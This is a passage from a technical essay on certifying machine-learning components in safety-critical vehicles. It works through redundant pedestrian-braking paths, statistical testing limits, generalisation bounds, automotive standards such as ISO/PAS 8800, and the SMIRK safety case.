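0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

or about 1 in 930, compared with 1 in 10,000 for independent paths. An emergency comes up once in 1,000 hours in the example, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian about once in a million hours instead of once in 10 million.

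The table also shows the effect of adding a third path that misses 1 in 100 and shares the same common causes. Any one path can trigger the brakes.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both of two paths miss | All of three paths miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

With β at 10 per cent, the third path brings almost no benefit. The team would do better to find and remove weaknesses the paths share, for example by moving one sensor to where it can see round parked vehicles, or giving it a separate power supply.

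The team can also measure how often the paths fail together. In a test with 10,000 pedestrians, two independent paths would both miss about 1 person, while paths with β at 10 per cent would both miss about 11. A test of this size can reveal a serious dependence, but only if it includes the conditions that cause it. Paths tested only on a dry track with nothing parked beside it may look independent when they are not.

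### Where guards work

Guards work best when a few measurable quantities define the danger, something other than the ML component can measure them, and a safe action is available in time. Keeping an aircraft inside a boundary is a good example. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) studies an autopilot that uses a neural network to fly in formation, with a guard that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area. The paper uses Leveson's accident model to help identify the constraints the guard must enforce.

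| Function | What the guard has to know | Where it can get this without ML | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Position on the runway | GPS and a map | Slow down or stop |
| Staying inside a set area | Position of the aircraft | Navigation equipment | Turn back |
| Recommending a drug dose | Size of the change in dose | The recommendation itself | Leave the decision to a doctor |
| Following another car | Distance and speeds | Radar | Brake |
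| Braking for pedestrians | Whether a person is in the way | Radar or laser sensors, which detect objects but identify them poorly | Brake, at some risk from traffic behind |
| Anticipating a child at the kerb | What the child will do next | No good source | Pass everyone slowly |

The absorption view is convincing for the first four functions, because the guard works however badly the network performs. It is weakest for the last, where slowing down for everyone removes most of the benefit of a network that recognises children. Pedestrian braking falls between these cases. A radar path lets the team demand less of the camera network, but the reduction is smaller than the simple multiplication suggests. With β at 10 per cent, each path could miss only about 1 pedestrian in 1,000, instead of 1 in 100, for the car to reach the original figure of one failure in 10 million hours.

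## Can testing show that failures are rare enough?

The braking calculation assumes a miss rate of 1 in 100 for each path in the simple version, and about 1 in 1,000 if 10 per cent of misses have a common cause. The team needs evidence for whichever rate it uses. Safety engineers have little practice at providing this for software, because they approve most conventional software without measuring how often it fails.

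### Approval without a failure rate

Under DO-178C, developers trace each part of a program to a requirement, and reviewers check the code against it. Testers write tests from the requirements and record the structural coverage, which is the parts of the code those tests run. Suppose the braking software has a branch that brakes more gently when the car tows a trailer. If every test passes but none ran that branch, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for the branch, and the team has to find out which. At the strictest level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

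None of this yields a failure rate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote the aviation guidance of the time, whose drafters had examined ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors and concluded that these "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. The guidance therefore set no numerical limit and relied on good practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far from sufficient. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind the SIL scale, is more favourable to statistics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

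With a neural network, the team also loses much of the evidence from good practice. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and reviewers have no readable logic to inspect. Code coverage can still be measured, but it means little. The program that runs a network multiplies and adds in the same sequence for every image, so one test case can give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

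Researchers have tried to fix the measure by counting which of the network's neurons, its small calculating units, the tests activate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) object in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning, so these measures may be unrelated to the property under test. For example, a set of images could activate every neuron without including a wheelchair user.

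An engineer who holds the absorption view can fairly reply that nobody measured the failure rate of flight software before approving it either. But a conventional program might contain no faults, and developers use tracing, review and coverage to look for them. Bensalem and colleagues write that failures in a network are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection. The team already knows that its camera network misses people, so it has to show how rarely this happens.

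### Counting emergencies without a miss

Suppose a path misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n emergencies without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a test so long that a path as bad as p would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Engineers describe such a result as 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below p. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the miss rate is below p, because the calculation does not include how likely a good path was before testing.

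| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| One path misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100 | 299 emergencies |
| One path misses at most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 emergencies |
| Both paths miss at most 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 emergencies |
| The car fails to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours | About 30 million driving hours |

A hundred cars driving day and night would take 34 years to cover 30 million hours. The last two rows describe the same evidence, because an emergency comes up once in 1,000 hours, so 30 million hours contain 30,000 emergencies. The team can avoid the wait by staging emergencies with a dummy on a test track. If each run takes ten minutes, 30,000 runs take 5,000 hours and 299 runs take about 50 hours.

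Splitting the claim between the two paths therefore reduces the testing about a hundredfold. The same 299 runs can test both paths if the car records what each one detected. Two claims at 95 per cent confidence leave only 90 per cent confidence that both are true, but 368 runs would restore 95 per cent. However, the team may multiply the two miss rates only if the paths fail independently, and 299 runs cannot establish that. If 10 per cent of misses have a common cause, both paths miss about 1 person in 930, and there is still a 72 per cent chance that 299 runs would include no double miss. Unless the team assumes independence, it needs all 30,000 runs.

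The path must also be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A path that misses 1 pedestrian in 500 has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 299 emergencies without a miss. After one miss, the team can still support the claim of 1 in 100, but it needs 473 emergencies in total with no further misses.

Evidence about the other hazard, hard braking for no reason, has to come from hours of driving rather than staged tests, because any stretch of ordinary road might set it off. The team can replay recorded drives through a new version of the network, but somebody has to do the driving first.

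### Where testing runs out

Aviation requires much lower failure rates than the braking example does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system allowed a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers would have to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

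Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also ruled out two shortcuts. One is to measure how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

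The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million, a 100-year test will most likely show no joint failure, and engineers will believe the system is about a thousand times safer than it is. The calculation depends on the probability of a joint failure, so testers have to measure it directly. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but never confirm it at such low failure rates. They accept the assumption of independence for physical faults in hardware when the parts have separate housings and power supplies. That would cover a power failure in the braking system but not a pedestrian who is hard to detect on both paths.

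Butler and Finelli identify one favourable case. A system that receives one input a day, but that testers can run ten times a second, could reach the same target in 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. Pedestrian emergencies are closer to the favourable case because they are rare on the road and quick to stage.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit from a different direction. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

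t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this formula, the chance of another 1,000 hours without a failure, after 1,000 failure-free hours, is one half. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reaches one half. The formula also gives a rule for expanding a fleet. After 30 million failure-free hours, the chance of no failure in the next 1.6 million hours is 95 per cent, and it is lower over any longer period.

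Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, so confidence in the repaired program requires a new period without failures. A team that retrains its network every few months may never complete such a period.

They do not think aviation's target is absurd. Even with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a single system would have about a 10 per cent chance of causing one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems. They recommend designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Under UK nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The braking team wants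 a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 from its two paths together, which is near the limit of what it can test.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did the equivalent calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in America. By the 3/p rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

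Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent lower, developers would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing an improvement at 95 per cent confidence. The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that the fleet matches human drivers on injuries. Robotaxi fleets have since driven many times that distance, but they have had injuries.

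*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for zero failures. It barely affects the 11 billion, because about 100 deaths would occur over that distance, enough for the approximation to work. Kalra and Paddock call their figures optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it has been falling for decades.

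These limits apply to any car, whatever its software, because they depend only on how rare the accident is. Machine learning makes them matter more because it weakens the other kinds of evidence.

### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theory offers another kind of guarantee, called a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data used to assess it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks for quantifiable bounds of this kind in its objective LM-04.

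The simplest case is a frozen network tested on n held-out images. If the images are independent samples from the distribution that the network will meet in use, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(true error ≥ observed error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

where ε is the margin. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, ε is 0.001 and n is about 1.5 million. If the network misses 0.9 per cent of pedestrians in a test of that size, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses less than 1 per cent.

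That is a lot of data for a modest claim, partly because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, including 50 per cent, where results vary most. A method that accounts for misses being rare needs only about 27,000 samples to reach the same conclusion. The team should therefore ask which bound a developer used before paying for a larger test.

Developers would prefer a bound they could calculate from the training data, with no separate test. Such a bound has to allow for the fact that training picked this network because it did well on those very images. One crude way is to count every network that training might have picked. If there are N of them, the formula becomes

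n = ln(N / 0.05) / (2ε²)

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would then require about 11 trillion images. With a million images, the margin would be 333 percentage points, which is useless to the team because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

Researchers have devised much tighter bounds than this. EASA had a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis try some of them on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft from photographs, and avoiding collisions between drones. According to the summary of the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final report* (2024), the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were "inconclusive" for deep networks, the kind that developers normally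 use on images. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights indicate good generalisation where it is poor.

Even a tight bound on the failure rate holds only if the samples are independent, and video frames are not. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 1.5 million images in 14 hours, but most of them show the same few people. The bound also applies only to the conditions that were sampled, so it no longer covers current traffic if electric scooters appear on the streets after the test, an example of distribution shift.

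The team would therefore like to check that its data represent the ODD. MLEAP also tested methods for this and found that none could isolate even some of the factors that make a data set complete and representative. All needed experts to interpret their results. The consortium advises adding statistical tests, simulation and close study of the remaining errors. A network that is 95 per cent accurate may be acceptable or dangerous, depending on which cases it gets wrong.

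So the numerical guarantee depends on a judgement about the data that nobody can yet quantify. This favours the process-change view, because the judgement needs evidence about how the team collected its images, and existing software practice doesn't require that evidence.

### Getting by with fewer trials

One response to shifting conditions is the scenario-by-scenario testing that the National Academies propose. If p_i is the miss rate in scenario i and w_i is the share of emergencies that occur there, the overall miss rate is

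p = Σ w_i · p_i

When the mix of scenarios changes, for example because the maker starts selling the car in a rainier country, the team can put the new shares into the formula without repeating the tests. The method still fails when something changes within a scenario, such as scooters appearing on dry streets in daylight.

Testing 1,024 scenarios with 299 emergencies in each would also require more than 300,000 emergencies in total. Existing image collections are too small to replace these tests. If Herd and colleagues' detector had found all 375 people on rainy nights, the result would have supported a miss rate of at most 0.8 per cent. Finding all 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk would have supported only a miss rate of at most 13 per cent.

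A second response is to count evidence from before the test. Conservative Bayesian methods do this without asking for a complete prior belief. The team states one thing it believes and with what confidence, and the method assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. Suppose the team is 90 per cent confident, from its design work, that both paths together miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000. It wants 95 per cent confidence in the weaker claim of 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the joint miss rate is either exactly 1 in 100,000 or just above 1 in 10,000. After n emergencies without a double miss, the odds in favour of the claim are at least

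(0.9 / 0.1) × [(1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.0001)]ⁿ

The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, which takes about 8,300 emergencies instead of 30,000. A team that starts with 80 per cent confidence needs about 17,300. A team that starts with 50 per cent needs 32,700, so its starting confidence doesn't reduce the testing required.

The 90 per cent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 per cent, the team would need eight earlier braking systems, built in the same way, that had all proved to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000. Few developers of learned components have such a record, and Littlewood and Strigini say nobody knows how to measure whether two software projects are similar enough for one to count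 as evidence about the other.

Using a system in service can add to the evidence, which is one reason Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as results come in. A maker would then release a few cars, count the hours they drive without failure, and expand the fleet as confidence grows. The first users carry more of the risk, and after each retraining of the network, it is unclear how much of the old record still applies.

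Simulation can supply 30,000 emergencies overnight, but it only measures how often the paths miss simulated pedestrians. Suppose that spray from a lorry blinds both sensors in 1 real emergency in 1,000, and the simulator doesn't include spray. The real joint miss rate would then be ten times the target, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it.

The team can check the simulator by staging real emergencies and recreating each one in simulation. If the results agree in all of 299 pairs, the 3/p rule gives 95 per cent confidence that they disagree in fewer than 1 emergency in 100. That is useful for a claim about one path but a hundred times too coarse for the joint claim of 1 in 10,000. The team would again need about 30,000 real emergencies to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the joint claim. Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare,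 because engineers can try to reproduce a simulated miss on the track.

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether by proving a property for every input in a range. Take a single neuron that outputs the larger of zero and 2x₁ − x₂. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between

2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

A verification tool can carry ranges of values through a network layer by layer, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs, but the method loses precision. For example, suppose two neurons both pass on the same x₁, which can vary within a range of width 0.2. Their difference is always zero, but a tool that keeps only the two ranges can show only that the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. More exact methods track how the values are related, but they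 need much more computation.

Bensalem and colleagues report that formal methods can handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of inputs that vary at once, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. MLEAP likewise found that most verifiable properties are local, meaning they hold near one particular input. Networks with few inputs are the exception. The drone collision-avoidance network takes only a few numbers as input and has to reproduce an existing table of correct manoeuvres, so engineers have a small space to search and a specification to check against. Bezzecchi and colleagues still count formal methods among the emerging techniques that EASA is exploring.

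A tool might prove that a neural network still detects the pedestrian in one photograph when every pixel is made slightly darker. Engineers could repeat the proof for thousands of photographs, but they would still need statistics to estimate how often pedestrians on the road will look like those in the photographs.

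## Road vehicles: how the standards have responded

If a braking team cannot show by testing alone that its network is good enough, it needs to know what other evidence an assessor will accept. In the car industry, standards specify that evidence. The industry has kept ISO 26262 and added newer documents to supplement it. What the new documents add, and what they leave unchanged, is fairly direct evidence of how much had to change.

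### Harm when nothing has broken

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not cover a network that runs as built but fails to detect a person. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the SOTIF process, based on a draft of the standard. Engineers analyse the risks of the function as specified and look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which it performs inadequately. Low sun or spray from a lorry might be triggering conditions for a camera. The engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know about, search for ones they don't, and estimate how likely drivers are to meet those that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and repeat the process. The process covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

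ISO 21448 keeps hazard analysis, requirements and testing from the older standard and adds the search for unknown scenarios. This search also applies to systems without machine learning, since a conventional radar can fail to distinguish a pedestrian from a metal barrier behind them. This fits the earlier conclusion that the difficulty lies mainly in the task.

### What the general standards say about AI

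The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 derives, advises against one use of AI at the higher integrity levels, though people often cite the standard as forbidding AI at those levels. A table of design techniques in its software part lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a rating of "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers may still use a technique with that rating if they justify it. The entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it doesn't apply to a network that detects pedestrians. But developers can't treat that omission as permission to use such a network, because the rest of the standard assumes that somebody wrote the software to a specification.

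The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI by usage level, meaning what the AI does in the system, and by technology class, meaning how far developers can use existing standards to show that it is safe. In Class I, existing standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but developers can identify additional methods to fill the gap. In Class III, nobody has identified such methods. So the absorption view is right about Class I, which might include a fitted formula with three coefficients that an engineer can read, but a deep network that detects pedestrians is Class II at best.

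ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, whose first part is meant to contain requirements. Neither document is specific to cars. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists TR 5469 alongside other general standards on data quality, risk management and AI life cycles.

### An AI life cycle inside the old one

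The car industry's own document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It applies to AI in production road vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for cases where the system performs inadequately without malfunctioning. It does not cover hazard analysis and risk assessment, which engineers do for the whole vehicle under the older standards. ISO/PAS 8800 applies once they have assigned a safety requirement to an AI system.

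*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows which standard covers each part of an AI system that estimates the charge in a car battery. The model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while an ordinary program that prepares data for it stays under ISO 26262, even though that program is part of the AI system. By the same rule, the radar processing, the braking software and the code that resizes the camera images would stay under ISO 26262, and only the network would move to ISO/PAS 8800.

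From there the team follows an AI safety life cycle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources that the AI safety requirements should draw on, including vehicle-level safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and shortcomings that appear in operation. The longest clause, at about 16 pages, covers data. It takes each data set through its own small V-model of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The clause on operation covers field data, periodic review of the safety argument, and retraining followed by renewed validation and approval. This process is close to the outer loop that the National Academies recommend.

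An annex compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. Judging by the contents list of the August 2024 draft, it covers the system-level part of ISO 26262 in about one page and the software part in about six. Page counts are a crude measure, but Salay and Czarnecki also found that the standard's software requirements needed many changes. Another annex works through an example of STPA. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for AI, but describes the new life cycle as an extension of the V-model.

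The main question ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open is how much evidence is enough. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on what would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document therefore sets no minimum accuracy for a pedestrian detector and no minimum amount of data, so each project has to construct its own argument that its evidence is enough.

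*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies another gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that the older standards don't provide a way to do this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. For the braking system, the missing step is the calculation behind the camera's limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 100. The paper also reports that its statistical methods work largely the same way whether or not a component uses machine learning, which supports the absorption view.

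ISO lists the document as "to be revised". That status dates from February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's copy of the ISO entry.

### How a network could earn an ASIL

Under ISO 26262, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) applies to a safety requirement, and the component that implements the requirement inherits it. A software team meets the level by using the methods the standard recommends for it. Many of those methods do not apply to neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a project-specific argument instead of providing an equivalent checklist. There is no agreement yet on what evidence would show that a neural network meets ASIL B or ASIL D.

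Decomposition is one way around the problem. ISO 26262 lets designers assign a requirement to two sufficiently independent parts, each able to meet it alone, and then develop the parts to lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can be split into two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one under ordinary quality management.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes using ASIL decomposition for AI. It would pair a hard-to-verify component in an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and with a safe state to fall back on. But if the monitor meets only ASIL B, the network must also meet ASIL B. The network can go without an ASIL only if the monitor meets the full ASIL D and can satisfy the safety requirement without the network.

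Decomposition therefore works in the same cases as the guards described earlier. A GPS monitor could take the whole rating for keeping an aircraft on a runway. For pedestrian braking, the radar path would have to take the whole rating for stopping the car, and it would sometimes brake for harmless objects. If the designers used the network to suppress those false alarms, a wrong answer from the network could cancel braking needed to save someone's life.

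### SMIRK, a complete safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system with exactly this arrangement. Borg and colleagues, from Swedish research institutes and companies, built it in a simulator so that they could publish a complete safety case for its ML component, along with the code and data. They used ISO 21448 for the system and AMLAS for the component. AMLAS is a method from the University of York with six stages:

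1. Establish which of the system's safety requirements the ML component has to meet, and in what surroundings.
2. Turn these into requirements that engineers can test on the component.
3. Specify and collect the data, keeping separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on the training.
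6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and together the stages produce 34 items of evidence.

The hazard analysis, done in a conventional workshop of the kind that ISO 26262 requires, identified two hazards. First, SMIRK might miss a pedestrian. The resulting collision would very likely be fatal, but the driver can often prevent it by braking. Second, SMIRK might brake when nothing is there, which is called ghost braking. This can also kill, and the driver can hardly counteract it. At equal exposure, ISO 26262 generally assigns the higher ASIL to the hazard that drivers cannot control, so ghost braking would tend to get the stricter rating.

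The ODD is deliberately limited to a simple rural road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line. The data come from 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes. The development data include two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification data show three other figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

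SMIRK brakes only if several checks pass. The radar must report an object less than 4 seconds from collision, and the network must identify a pedestrian in the camera image. A monitor must then accept the image as similar to the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossibilities such as people flying. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. SMIRK uses the monitor only for objects at least 10 metres away, because it was unreliable at close range.

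An independent team tested the component on the verification images, with these results:

| Requirement, within 80 metres unless stated | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

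The component fails the limit on false detections without the monitor. The verification team concluded that it met every requirement with the monitor, but the test in the last row used a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, while the test allowed them in 3 per cent. The component with its monitor passes only the looser limit.

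The monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, counted by image. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car. The paper's results for each pedestrian figure show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92 per cent, were of the construction worker. The development data included nobody dressed like him, so the monitor probably rejected him as unfamiliar. Its designers had asked for a check on unfamiliar input, so it was working as intended even though it rejected a person. After the monitor rejects an object once, SMIRK keeps treating that object as an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether.

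SMIRK with its monitor missed an average of 3.2 per cent across the three pedestrian figures, below the 7 per cent limit. But the construction worker appears in roughly a third of the images within 50 metres, so it missed him in more than 8 per cent of those. Applying the limit to each kind of pedestrian separately would have revealed this failure, and also limiting how much the monitor may reduce detection would have shown that the monitor caused it.

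The whole system did better than these figures might suggest. In 25 simulated emergencies, four of them with the construction worker, it always began braking as soon as the radar reported the danger. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25, because the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. It also passed 25 variations with slightly altered distances and speeds, and it never braked for the geometric shapes. The team chose these 50 emergencies to cover combinations of conditions, so they are not a random sample of real ones. If they were, they would support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that SMIRK misses at most about 6 per cent of pedestrians.

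Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The simulated scenes contain only what somebody added to them, so the network received little training in ignoring things that are not people. All the pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the shapes share another. Nobody has analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real car, and the team warns against ever installing SMIRK in one. Industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what, which weakens the evidence. The safety case is also large, even for this tiny ODD.

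Later work has extended the data and the method. *PCICF* (2025) adds scenes with up to three pedestrians, because the original scenes have only one each and so represent city crossings poorly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error rather than from labelled examples. A public safety case of this kind for a car on real roads would be much better evidence of how well the method works.

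### When the car has no driver

SMIRK's developers could rely on a driver to brake when the system failed to detect someone. A self-driving car has no driver to control the hazard, so its maker has to justify the safety of all the car's driving.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, was an early response. It keeps the safety case used in older industries, and developers can use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as part of that case. It adds long lists of topics the safety case must address, including training data, unusual road users and maintenance. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements in service that can reveal false claims in the safety case. It does not set a road test or a required level of accuracy. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems within the ISO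 family, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to their ML components.

Governments have now taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules don't cover driver aids, so they would not apply to the braking system. Countries voted on identical rules under two treaties, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Under a 1958 agreement, a maker with approval in one member country can sell the car in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, under which approval in one country doesn't carry over to the others. The law firm Sidley adds that its members must implement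 the rules through their own domestic procedures.

As of early October 2026, the version under the 1958 agreement was probably not yet in force. An official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption. The January date is more credible because it comes from a named official and because new regulations under that agreement normally take effect only after an objection period of about six months.

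The rules depend on a safety management system and a safety case, both of which the maker must produce. The safety management system is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of a vehicle's life, and auditors check it. The safety case is the maker's argument that the particular driving system poses no unreasonable risk. According to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on these and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

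Testing still matters as evidence. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road trials, according to a summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* proposal. UN News (2026) reports that their simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria. After release, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance.

The January draft requires performance at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Turning this into a miss rate for a camera network is as hard as turning "better than a human" into one. The maker has to propose and defend the numbers, so a lot depends on how well assessors can challenge the argument. China appears to want more detail. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving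 systems* (2026) reports that the country is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the UN rules with more specific requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

### What survived at each level

| Level | Step | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Finding hazards and rating their risk | Kept, with a wider idea of what can cause harm |
| Vehicle | Giving safety requirements to each part | Kept, but engineers lack a settled way to turn vehicle risk into error rates for a network |
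| Vehicle | Testing the assembled system | Kept, with an added search for unknown scenarios |
| Vehicle | Safety case | Kept, and more depends on it because the standards set few numerical limits |
| Component | Coding rules and code review | Kept for conventional software, with little use for the network |
| Component | Integrity level | Kept for conventional software, unsettled for the network |
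| Component | Requirements, checks and maintenance for data sets | New |
| Component | Measures and limits for learned errors | New |
| Component | Retraining, followed by renewed validation and approval | New as a planned part of the life cycle |

The absorption view has largely prevailed at the level of the whole vehicle. An engineer who learned to analyse hazards and allocate requirements under ISO 26262 would recognise the work in SMIRK's safety case, and the additions from ISO 21448 would have been useful even without machine learning. But the process-change view is right about the machine learning component, because most of what the braking team would have to show about its network has no equivalent in the software part of ISO 26262.

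The evidence for continuity is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the ISO subcommittee that wrote ISO/PAS 8800 is also responsible for ISO 26262. Carmakers have invested heavily in complying with ISO 26262, so both they and the subcommittee had reasons to extend it whether or not a fresh start would have been safer.

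## Aircraft: how regulators and standards bodies have responded

Aviation standards bodies have also extended their existing standards, but unlike ISO/PAS 8800, their draft standard for machine learning excludes every function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Regulators must approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters service, so their negotiations with manufacturers show in some detail which parts of existing practice both sides still accept.

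### From aircraft function to software

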